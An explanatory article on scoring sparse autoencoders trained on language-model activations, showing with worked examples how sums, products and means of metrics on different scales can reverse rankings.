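# Composite scores for sparse autoencoders: what goes wrong when quantities on different scales are combined

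## Sparse autoencoders and the quantities used to score them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Single entries rarely mean anything on their own. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept that a person can name.

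Researchers have no agreed test of whether an SAE has achieved this. They count how many directions are in use at once, measure how closely the sum matches the original vector, and ask a language model to describe what a direction responds to, among many other measures. Some then use a formula to combine several of these quantities, called components, into a single number, called a composite score. What the score can mean depends on its components, which differ more than their names suggest.

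### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, the standard version computes

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The resulting vector h has one entry, called an activation, for each latent (a unit of the dictionary). A latent is active on a token when its activation is above zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its activation, then adds up the results and another offset. The sum x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

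The number of latents is the SAE's width, and it is larger than the number of entries in x. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has activation vectors with 2,304 entries. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on its activations with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. SAEs are made this wide because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can store far more concepts than it has dimensions because only a few concepts are present in any one text.

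Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations, and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. Researchers use this penalty to keep down L0, the average number of latents active on an input, because L0 is a count that changes in jumps and gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

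So the training loss is itself a weighted sum of unlike terms. Recording the same model activations on a scale ten times larger multiplies the reconstruction error by a hundred but the penalty by only ten, so the same λ balances the two differently. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescale activations to a standard size during training, which helps their settings carry over better between layers and models. The loss also has a loophole, because halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, close it by holding every direction at length one. Some newer designs drop the penalty altogether. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

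### Why a low training loss is not a good grade

A training objective has to be smooth, take little compute to evaluate, and push one network in a useful direction. A measure of quality, by contrast, has to rank finished SAEs, including SAEs that different people trained in different ways. The loss cannot rank two SAEs trained with different values of λ, because their losses come from different formulas.

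The loss can also rank the worse of two SAEs first when both use the same λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a small example with one latent, λ = 1 and a true value of 1. If the latent's activation is a, the loss is (1 − a)² + a. A perfect reconstruction (a = 1) has a loss of 1, while a = ½ has the lowest possible loss, 0.75. Training therefore leads to a reconstruction half the true value, with no gain in sparsity, since one latent is active either way. This is called shrinkage, and it is a known fault of SAEs trained with the penalty above.

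Replacing the penalty with L0 itself would remove shrinkage, but not the deeper problem that an SAE can score well without being informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per token. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly at an L0 of 1, yet a researcher would learn nothing from it about the model's concepts.

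Real SAEs show a milder form of the same gap. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs and found that the Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine concepts in nested groups, reconstructed slightly worse than its rivals at a given L0 but did best on five of eight evaluations at the usual sparsities. Two of those five have since proved unreliable at their standard settings, so its lead should be treated with some caution. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides firmer evidence from artificial data. It generated activation vectors from known features, which made it possible to check what an SAE had learned. One design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, improved its reconstructions without learning the true features.

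Nobody can run that check on a real language model, because nobody has a list of the features it uses. (Here a "feature" is a concept as the model stores it, and a "latent" is a unit of the SAE.) With such a list, researchers could score an SAE simply by matching its latents to features and counting the matches. Without one, they use proxies, which are quantities they can measure and expect to rise or fall with the quality they can't measure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) admit in *SAEBench*, the blog post that preceded the paper, that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

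### The common measures

SAEBench consists of eight evaluations: loss recovered, autointerp, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and unlearning. It reports the eight results separately, with no total score. Shu and colleagues divide such measures into structural ones, which test whether the SAE meets its training objective, and functional ones, which test whether it is useful.

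Among the structural measures, L0 gives the sparsity. Mean squared error is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over many tokens. Explained variance expresses the same error as a share: it is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the activations. Loss recovered leaves the activation vector aside and looks at the model's output. The researcher runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and records how well it still predicts the next token:

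loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

H_orig is the prediction loss of the untouched model, H_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_zero is the loss when the researcher sets the activation to zero (a zero ablation). For example, if these losses were 2.5, 2.8 and 12.5, the loss recovered would be (2.8 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.97. L0, explained variance and loss recovered often appear together, as in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specialised subject areas.

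Autointerp, short for automated interpretability, tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a description. A language-model judge then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the score, which is the share of correct predictions. SAEBench uses 14 texts per latent, ten of them random. A judge that answered "no" every time would score 10/14, or about 0.71, if none of the random texts activated the latent.

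The next measures need labelled concepts. Sparse probing picks the few latents (often just one) that differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone and scores its accuracy on new texts. Absorption is a fault in which one latent takes over part of another's concept. Every token "short" begins with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by folding "starts with S" into its latent for "short". The "starts with S" latent then fails to fire on that word for no visible reason. The absorption score is the share of a first-letter concept that latents like the one for "short" carry in place of the concept's main latents. Lower is better, but the SAEBench paper reports 1 minus the score so that higher is better, while the earlier blog post did not. Anyone comparing absorption figures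 from two sources has to check which version each uses.

Three measures score the effect of intervening on latents. RAVEL, named after a dataset of entities and their attributes, tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often the other attributes survive. An intervention that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5.

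Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased probe. The researcher trains it only on male professors and female nurses, so that it mixes up gender and profession, then zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the probe on a balanced set:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on profession before the intervention, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 0.60, 0.67 and 0.95, the SCR score is (0.67 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.20, which means the intervention achieved a fifth of the possible improvement.

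Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe per class, zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, and compares the accuracy lost by that class's probe with the accuracy lost by the others. Suppose the targeted class's probe falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the others fall from 0.90 to 0.88. The difference between the two losses is 0.28, but the formula that Karvonen and colleagues print gives −0.28. They describe a high score as good, and published scores are positive, so anyone who recomputes TPP from the paper should reverse the sign.

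The eighth evaluation, unlearning, measures how far accuracy on biology questions drops when latents linked to dangerous biology are suppressed. Only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 0.99 count.

Steering ratings come from benchmarks other than SAEBench. Steering changes a model's output by adding a latent's direction to its activations (x becomes x + αd, where α is the strength and d the direction) or by fixing the latent's value. A language-model judge then grades the resulting text. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the judge gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) rates the presence of the concept from 0 to 4 and subtracts the higher of two control ratings, one without steering and one with a random direction.

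| Measure | Kind of value | Unit | Possible range | Better | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count | latents per token | 0 to the width | depends on the use | no latent is ever active |
| Mean squared error | squared distance | squared activation units | 0 upwards, no limit | lower | exact reconstruction |
| Explained variance | ratio | none | at most 1, can be negative | higher | no better than always giving the average activation |
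| Loss recovered | ratio of loss differences | none | normally 0 to 1 | higher | as harmful as a zero ablation |
| Autointerp | accuracy of a judge's predictions | share of texts | 0 to 1 | higher | every prediction wrong |
| Sparse probing | accuracy | share of texts | 0 to 1 | higher | every classification wrong |
| RAVEL | average of two success rates | share of predictions | 0 to 1 | higher | no intended change succeeds, no other attribute survives |
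| SCR | ratio of accuracy differences | none | normally 0 to 1, can be negative | higher | the intervention left accuracy unchanged |
| TPP | difference of accuracy drops | accuracy | −1 to 1 | higher | all probes suffer equally |
| Absorption | ratio | none | 0 to 1 | lower (higher if reported as 1 − score) | no absorption found |
| Steering rating, Wu and colleagues | judge's rating | grade | 0, 1 or 2 | higher | lowest grade |
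| Steering rating, Tan and colleagues | judge's rating | grade | 0 to 4 | higher | lowest grade |

Few of the quantities in the table match in every column. Even among the quantities that run from 0 to 1, zero means total failure for sparse probing, no effect for SCR and a perfect result for absorption. Guessing would also score far above zero on the accuracies.

Whether a higher or lower L0 is better depends on the metric. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 tends to help autointerp, that a high L0 helps loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP, and that sparse probing and SCR sometimes do best at intermediate values. They therefore compare SAEs at several sparsities.

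Typical values differ as much as ranges do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the suite repeatedly on a single SAE of about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. The average was 0.839 for autointerp, 0.722 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.706 for RAVEL. SCR was 0.174 when the evaluation removed ten latents and 0.351 when it removed 500, and TPP was 0.094 with 50 latents and 0.345 with 500. A gain of 0.05 would be 6% of the autointerp score and more than half of the smaller TPP score. The measures also differ in how much they vary when the evaluation is rerun with a new random seed.

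### Composite scores and the case for one number

Published composite scores combine quantities like these in several ways. Three of them fit on a line each:

- a sum with a penalty: C + I − 0.25 × S, from Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, where C is the latents' contrast between two opposed stories, I their departure from their average response, and S the SAE's sparsity;
- a harmonic mean: 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which Wu and colleagues compute from the judge's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency;
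- a quotient: the SCR formula above, which turns three accuracies into one figure.

The components of a composite score can themselves be composites. SCR combines accuracies, and RAVEL averages two rates.

There are good practical reasons to want a single score. Someone who trains an SAE saves copies of it along the way, called checkpoints, and eventually has to choose one. Karvonen and colleagues observed that different measures stop improving at different points in training, so the best checkpoint can depend on the measure. A single score also leaves fewer results to compare. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, and eight results for each would make about 1,600 figures, even before varying the number of latents in a probe.

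Researchers who propose new designs need a ranking too. Chanin describes a field that progresses through small comparisons, such as testing a changed penalty or activation function, with later work building on whichever variant won. Separate scores may not identify a single winner, as the results of Tan and colleagues show. They asked AI agents to search an SAE with 131,072 latents for the latent that best matched a given concept, and scored the chosen latents on how strongly they activate, how selectively they activate and how well they steer. Claude Opus 5 led on strength, Kimi K3 on selectivity and Grok 4.6 on steering. The plain average of the three scores puts Kimi K3 first with 65.82 and Claude Opus 5 second with 65.41. Tan and colleagues present this average as a default summary for a leaderboard and report the three scores beside it.

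Automated searches have the strictest need for a single score. A program that tries thousands of training settings must decide whether to keep each new candidate or the previous best. A single score settles this except in a tie, whereas eight separate scores settle it only when one candidate is at least as good on all eight, which is rare when a change in L0 improves some measures and worsens others. The amount of computation also matters, since a search must compute its target repeatedly. Gulko and colleagues designed their score to run without an external language-model judge, partly to reduce this computation.

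Karvonen and colleagues reject a composite score for their own suite. They write that their metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score" because users want different things from an SAE, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. These objections are serious, but in the same paper they recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable balance across the metrics, and balancing eight metrics requires giving each some weight. A composite score also weights the metrics, but it makes the weights explicit so that readers can check them.

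## Check that the arithmetic means something: units, zero points and scale types

Most components of a composite score can be expressed in more than one equally valid unit. Accuracy can be a proportion or a percentage, and L0 can be a number of active latents or a fraction of the dictionary. If two SAEs swap places when the units change, their ranking reflects the choice of units. This is worth checking before looking at the weights, because the meaning of a weight depends on the units.

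### Scale types and permitted changes

The usual way to check whether arithmetic is meaningful comes from psychology. Starting in 1932, a British committee debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness could be measured, and its members never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, each supporting different calculations. He distinguished four types of scale by how the numbers on them can be changed without losing information.

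| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | which thing is which | any relabelling that keeps different things apart | the index number of a latent |
| Ordinal | order | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | order and the size of differences | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius |
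| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | multiplying by a positive constant | L0 |

Stevens accepts a statistic for a given scale only if it still holds after every change the scale permits, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same two days are 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. On both scales, though, the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the rule by noting that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a statistic should not depend on which of them a person uses. Under this rule, a composite score should rank SAEs the same way after any permitted change to any component.

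A number's scale type depends on what it is meant to measure. An autointerp score has a true zero when it measures the share of correct predictions, so 0.8 is twice 0.4. But 0 is not a useful zero point when the score is meant to measure how well a description fits a latent, because a judge that always answers "no" can score about 0.71 on SAEBench's test. L0 is a ratio scale for the number of active latents, but nobody has shown that halving it makes an SAE twice as easy to understand. Grades from a language-model judge are ordinal unless someone shows that the steps between grades are equal.

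Psychologists routinely break Stevens's rule by averaging ordinal scores, and he did not want to ban every such calculation. He conceded that "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results", but warned that these averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Someone building a composite score can likewise use the rule as a test rather than a prohibition, by rewriting each component in another defensible form, recomputing the ranking and checking whether it changes.

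### What sums, products and means require

The table compares two invented SAEs under four common formulas. SAE M has an autointerp score of 0.85 and a loss recovered of 0.90, while SAE N has 0.80 and 0.97. For each formula, the table gives both composite scores and the winner using the original values, with one component in percent, and with 0.71 subtracted from autointerp (leaving 0.14 for M and 0.09 for N).

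| Formula | Original values | One component in percent | Autointerp counted from 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | N, 1.77 to 1.75 | M, 85.90 to 80.97 | N, 1.06 to 1.04 |
| Product | N, 0.776 to 0.765 | N, 77.6 to 76.5 | M, 0.126 to 0.087 |
| Geometric mean | N, 0.881 to 0.875 | N, 8.81 to 8.75 | M, 0.355 to 0.295 |
| Harmonic mean | N, 0.877 to 0.874 | M, 1.68 to 1.59 | M, 0.242 to 0.165 |

(The component in percent is autointerp in the first three rows and loss recovered in the last.)

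Moving a component's zero point doesn't change the ranking by sum, because subtracting 0.71 from both autointerp scores lowers both totals equally. Changing one component's unit can change the ranking. If autointerp is given in percent, M's lead becomes 5 instead of 0.05 and far outweighs N's lead of 0.07 in loss recovered. The components of a sum therefore need a common unit, or weights that convert them into one. These weights have units themselves, so anyone who changes a component's unit has to change its weight too. For example, a weight of 1 on a proportion corresponds to a weight of 0.01 on a percentage.

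Autointerp and loss recovered have different units, even though both normally run from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.01 in autointerp is one more correct prediction in a hundred, while a gain of 0.01 in loss recovered is 1% of the gap in loss between an intact model and an ablated one. The equal ranges do not make these two gains equally valuable.

Rescaling the components to a common range can make the ranking of two SAEs depend on which other SAEs are in the comparison. Suppose a researcher gives the worst SAE a 0 on each component and the best a 1, then adds the results. If M and N are compared with a third SAE that has an autointerp score of 0.60 and a loss recovered of 0.89, N beats M by 1.80 to 1.13. If the third SAE has 0.79 and 0.50 instead, M beats N by 1.85 to 1.17, even though M and N haven't changed. Choosing a fixed range before the comparison avoids this.

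A product, by contrast, tolerates a change of unit but not a change of zero point. Switching one component to percent multiplies every SAE's product by 100 and leaves the order unchanged. Moving a component's zero changes the ratios between SAEs, and a product depends on those ratios. M's autointerp is 1.06 times N's when counted from 0, but about 1.56 times N's when counted from 0.71. Every component of a product therefore needs a ratio scale, with a zero that means "none of this quality". Multiplying a component by 5 does not give it more weight in a product, but raising it to a power does. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its components' logarithms, and the power becomes the component's weight in that sum. Stevens, too, allows logarithms only for ratio scales.

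Quotients have the same requirements as products, and the denominator must also not be close to zero. However, a quotient of two differences is still meaningful when the original quantity has only an interval scale, because an added constant cancels within each difference and a change of unit cancels between numerator and denominator. Loss recovered and SCR both have this form. Loss recovered, for example, stays the same if the researcher measures all three prediction losses in bits instead of natural-logarithm units.

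The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so it gives the same ranking as the product and has the same requirements, but it also needs positive values. The harmonic mean is the strictest of the four formulas in the table. It adds reciprocals, so it needs a common unit, as a sum does, and reciprocals make sense only with a true zero. The smaller numbers dominate it, so when loss recovered is expressed in percent, the score depends almost entirely on autointerp and M wins.

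### One set of measurements, two winners

A more realistic formula mixes these operations. Suppose a researcher wants an SAE that is faithful, easy to describe and sparse, and defines

Q = loss recovered × autointerp / L0

Q, an invented score, multiplies loss recovered by the autointerp score and divides the result by L0. Two invented SAEs, A and B, both have an autointerp score of 0.84. A has a loss recovered of 0.99 and an L0 of 80, while B has a loss recovered of 0.80 and an L0 of 20. Q is 0.99 × 0.84 / 80 = 0.0104 for A and 0.80 × 0.84 / 20 = 0.0336 for B, so B ranks higher, with a score more than three times A's.

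Now suppose that the researcher writes fidelity as 1/(1 − loss recovered). The denominator is the SAE's damage to the model as a share of the ablation's damage, so fidelity is the ablation's damage divided by the SAE's, which is 100 for A and 5 for B. The score becomes 100 × 0.84 / 80 = 1.05 for A and 5 × 0.84 / 20 = 0.21 for B, so A scores five times as high as B.

Both versions use the same measurements and put A ahead on fidelity, but by different ratios. A's fidelity is 1.24 times B's when the values are 0.99 and 0.80, and 20 times B's when they are 100 and 5. Since A has four times B's L0 and the same autointerp score, A wins only if its fidelity is more than four times B's. Replacing 100 and 5 with their base-10 logarithms, 2 and 0.70, gives a third version, in which B wins again, by 0.029 to 0.021.

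The change 1/(1 − x) is not permitted on a ratio scale, and A does recover 1.24 times as large a share of the loss as B. But the researcher used loss recovered to stand for fidelity, and nobody has shown that fidelity is proportional to that share. A user who cares about the remaining damage has just as good a reason to compare A's 1% with B's 20%. To keep Q, the researcher would have to argue that a 1% relative gain in loss recovered makes up for a 1% relative increase in L0, because the two changes cancel in Q.

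L0 requires a similar choice, because a lower value is supposed to be better and the formula has to reverse its direction. One way is to divide by L0. Another is to multiply by the share of latents that stay inactive, 1 − L0/width. If both SAEs have 65,536 latents, this share is 99.88% for A and 99.97% for B, so sparsity hardly affects the scores, which are 0.831 for A and 0.672 for B. In the original Q, sparsity decides the result, since A would score far below B even with a perfect loss recovered of 1. Lowering L0 further is also the easiest way to raise Q.

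### Zero ablation or mean ablation

The zero point of loss recovered depends on the choice of ablation method. Rajamanoharan et al. and Karvonen et al. both use zero ablation, which replaces each activation vector with zeros. A researcher could instead use mean ablation, which replaces each vector with the average over many tokens. That average is normally closer to a real activation than zeros are, so mean ablation should raise the loss less.

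An invented model has a prediction loss of 2.5 when untouched, 12.5 under zero ablation and 5.0 under mean ablation. The loss is 2.6 with A's reconstruction and 4.5 with B's. Measured from zero ablation, the loss recovered is 0.99 for A and 0.80 for B, as before. Measured from mean ablation, it is (2.6 − 5.0) / (2.5 − 5.0) = 0.96 for A and (4.5 − 5.0) / (2.5 − 5.0) = 0.20 for B. With the mean-ablation values, Q is 0.0101 for A and 0.0084 for B, so A now scores higher.

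Changing the baseline multiplies the unrecovered share of every SAE by the same number, here 4 (from 0.01 to 0.04 and from 0.20 to 0.80). This never changes the order on loss recovered alone, so the choice of baseline matters little if a paper reports loss recovered as a separate result. When loss recovered is combined with other quantities, though, changing the baseline moves the zero, which can reorder a product, and changes the unit, which can reorder a sum unless the researcher adjusts the weight. In this example, A wins if the mean-ablation loss is below about 5.1; otherwise B wins.

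A lower baseline can also make loss recovered negative. If the mean-ablation loss were 4.0, B would raise the loss more than the ablation does, and its loss recovered would be −0.33. B's Q would then fall as its autointerp score improved and rise as its L0 increased, the reverse of what is intended.

There is a good argument for mean ablation when measuring what the latents contribute, because an SAE could output roughly the average activation from its learned offset alone, with no active latents. In the invented model, such an SAE would have a loss recovered of 0.75 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. Explained variance already uses the average activation as its zero. Neither baseline is wrong for loss recovered, but anyone who reports a score that multiplies by loss recovered should state the baseline, and scores with different baselines should not be compared.

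Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) choose a zero point for a similar reason in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They measure how closely the latents of SAEs trained on vision models match concepts that people have labelled in images. A wider SAE tends to score higher just because it has more latents to choose from, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights. A score of zero then means that the match is no better than this matching method would produce by chance.

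### L0 as a count or a fraction

When SAEs differ in width, which one is sparser can depend on whether L0 is expressed as a count or as a fraction of the latents. An SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80 uses 0.12% of its latents on an average token, while an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40 uses 0.24%. If the two were equal in loss recovered and autointerp, the narrower one would have twice the Q of the wider one with L0 as a count, but half of it with L0 as a fraction.

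Converting L0 from a count to a fraction means dividing it by the SAE's width. Among SAEs of equal width, this is an ordinary change of unit and is harmless in a product. Across widths, it divides L0 by a different number for each width, which no scale type permits. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of three widths, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. An L0 of 40 is about 1% of the latents in the narrowest and 0.06% in the widest, so anyone designing a composite score for the whole collection would first have to choose between the count and the fraction.

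Published descriptions of sparsity also differ. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes its SAEs as about 9% sparse because 2,048 of the 24,576 latents (8.3%) are active at a time. That count is about twice the highest L0 in the collection of Karvonen and colleagues.

Whether to use the count or the fraction depends on the purpose. The count is the number of latents a person has to look up to explain one token. The fraction is the share of tokens on which an average latent fires, about one token in 820 for the wider SAE above and one in 410 for the narrower. A researcher who wants specific latents might therefore prefer the fraction, but adding latents that never fire lowers it without making the latents that do fire any more specific.

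### Averages of normalised results

Units also disappear if a researcher divides each result by that of a reference, such as a baseline SAE, and averages the ratios, but the ranking can then depend on the reference. Computer scientists argued over this method in the 1980s, when they compared machines by their running times on several programs. Suppose computer X takes 10 seconds on one program and 40 on another, while computer Y takes 20 seconds on each. Relative to X, Y's times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y seems 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 0.5 and 2, which have the same average, so X seems 25% slower.

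In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so X and Y tie whichever is the reference. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook treatment, explains that the choice of reference cannot affect the comparison because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means.

In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) objected that the geometric mean is consistent here but "consistently wrong". X takes 50 seconds to run both programs and Y takes 40, so Y is faster for anyone who runs each program once, yet the geometric mean rates them equal. Smith gives a more striking example, taken from Fleming and Wallace, with three processors and two programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

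| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y is the slowest processor by the arithmetic mean and the fastest by the geometric mean. Smith notes that Fleming and Wallace accepted the arithmetic mean for raw times, so the dispute was about what to do after normalising. Smith advised combining the raw results first, then dividing by the reference.

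Smith also explains when to use a harmonic mean. In his example, one computer runs two programs of equal size at 100 million and 0.1 million operations per second, and another runs both at 5 million. The first computer takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the second takes 40, yet the arithmetic mean of the rates is about ten times higher for the first (50.1 million against 5.0 million). The harmonic means, 0.2 million and 5.0 million, agree with the times because the harmonic mean of these rates is total operations divided by total time.

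Smith could call one mean right and another wrong because he could check them against the time a user has to wait. Loss recovered, autointerp and L0 do not add up to any such total. The geometric mean keeps the ranking of SAEs from depending on which one is the baseline, but it still treats doubling one component as making up for halving any other, and researchers have to justify that exchange rate. The ranking can still change if a researcher moves a component's zero point or replaces loss recovered with 1/(1 − loss recovered). The method also fails when a component is zero or negative, as with the SCR score of −0.055 that Härle and colleagues report for one of their ordinary SAEs.

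### A published product: the feature monosemanticity score

Härle and colleagues propose a composite score that both multiplies and adds. A latent is monosemantic if it represents one concept and nothing else, and their feature monosemanticity score (FMS) tests how far a single latent captures a given concept. It needs texts with labels for the concept, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, and it has three components:

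- Capacity, a₀, is the accuracy of the best single latent at telling the two kinds of text apart. A decision tree, a classifier that sorts texts by a series of thresholds on the latents, picks this latent for its first split.
- Local disentanglement is 2 × (a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best latent that remains after the researcher removes the first one. A large drop means that no other latent can take its place.
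- Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over a₀ as the tree grows deeper and uses more latents. A small gain means that the other latents add little.

The score for one concept is

FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

and the researchers average it over concepts. They also define versions that remove more than one latent before measuring the drop. They use the score to compare an ordinary SAE with a guided one, which they train with concept labels so that a chosen latent responds to each concept. For Shakespearean style, the ordinary SAE has a capacity of 0.69, a local score of 0.02 and a global score of 0.80, so its FMS is 0.69 × 0.82 / 2 = 0.28. The guided SAE has 0.89, 0.34 and 0.95, which gives 0.57.

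Multiplying by a₀ requires a true zero, which accuracy lacks here because guessing gives 0.5 when the two kinds of text are equally common. An SAE with no information about a concept has an accuracy of 0.5 throughout. Its local score is 0 and its global score is 1, because extra latents do not help, so its FMS is 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. The ordinary SAE averages 0.27 over the concepts in the paper. (A real untrained SAE could score differently, which only a control run would show.) An SAE that spreads a concept over many latents can score below the one with no information. If its best latent reaches an accuracy of 0.55, removing that latent changes nothing, and the deeper trees average 0.95, then its local score is 0, its global score is 0.60, and its FMS is 0.55 × 0.60 / 2 = 0.165.

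Measuring capacity from the guessing level, as 2 × (a₀ − 0.5), would give an SAE with no information a score of zero. On Shakespearean style, the ordinary SAE's score would fall to 0.16 and the guided SAE's to 0.50, so the guided SAE's advantage would grow from a factor of two to more than three. Härle and colleagues state that guided SAEs achieve "roughly twice the monosemanticity", but that factor depends on where the scale's zero is set.

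The sum inside the brackets requires a common unit. The factor of 2 in the local score stretches it to the range from 0 to 1, since accuracy cannot fall by more than 0.5 without dropping below guessing. The global score has no such factor. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the average gain is at most 1 − a₀ and the global score is at least a₀. In effect, the global score runs from 0.5 to 1, a range half as wide as the local score's.

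The factor of 2 can matter in a close comparison. When Härle and colleagues fine-tuned existing SAEs with their method, the FMS was 0.49 for toxicity and 0.46 for Shakespearean style. Without the factor of 2, the scores would be 0.425 and 0.428, which is a tie given the rounding of the published components. Whether the toxicity latent counts as more monosemantic therefore depends on a scaling constant.

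The researchers checked one alternative to their formula, a harmonic mean of the local and global scores. They preferred the arithmetic mean because they wanted a high score on one component to count even when the other is low, and because the harmonic mean is unstable when a component is close to zero. With the harmonic mean, the ordinary SAE's average falls from 0.27 to 0.03 and the guided SAE's from 0.52 to 0.38. The guided SAE still scores higher, but by a factor of more than twelve instead of about two.

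The guided SAE scores higher on capacity, local disentanglement and global disentanglement for toxicity, for Shakespearean style and for the average over 24 kinds of private information. Any composite score that rises with each of these components therefore ranks it first. The published components support the claim that the guided SAE is more monosemantic by these measures, but not a specific figure for how much more.

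## Find out how much each component really counts

Equal weights do not give the components of a sum equal influence, because the component that varies most among the candidates mostly determines their order. Suppose a researcher adds autointerp and loss recovered, each with a weight of 1, and the candidate SAEs range from 0.82 to 0.85 on autointerp and from 0.70 to 0.98 on loss recovered. A higher autointerp score can offset a deficit of at most 0.03 in loss recovered, so loss recovered determines the result of most comparisons. If the candidates varied much less on loss recovered than on autointerp, the same formula would rank them mostly by autointerp.

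It helps to compute both the exchange rate between components and the effective weight of each. The exchange rate is how much one component must change to offset a one-unit change in another and keep the composite score the same, and it follows from the formula. The effective weight is how much a component actually affects the ranking, which also depends on the candidates being compared.

### Exchange rates

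To find an exchange rate, raise one component slightly and work out how far another can fall before the composite score is back where it started. In calculus terms, this is a ratio of partial derivatives, where each derivative is the rate at which the score y changes when only one component changes:

exchange rate = (∂y/∂x₁) / (∂y/∂x₂)

The last column of the table takes an autointerp score of 0.80 as x₁, a loss recovered of 0.95 as x₂, and equal weights.

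| Formula | Exchange rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁/w₂ | 1.00 |
| Weighted product or geometric mean | (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁) | 1.19 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁)² | 1.41 |

With the harmonic mean, a gain of 0.01 in autointerp makes up for a fall of about 0.014 in loss recovered. Only the sum has the same exchange rate at all component values. In a product, the rate becomes extreme when a component is close to zero. For an SAE with an autointerp score of 0.84 and an SCR of 0.35, a gain of 0.01 in autointerp makes up for a fall of 0.0042 in SCR. If the SCR is 0.02, the same gain makes up for a fall of only 0.0002.

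Economists ran into this problem with the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations combines life expectancy, schooling and income to compare countries. In 2010, it replaced the index's weighted sum with a geometric mean so that a high score on one component would no longer fully make up for a low one on another. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, pointed out that the change also greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not notice. The new index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

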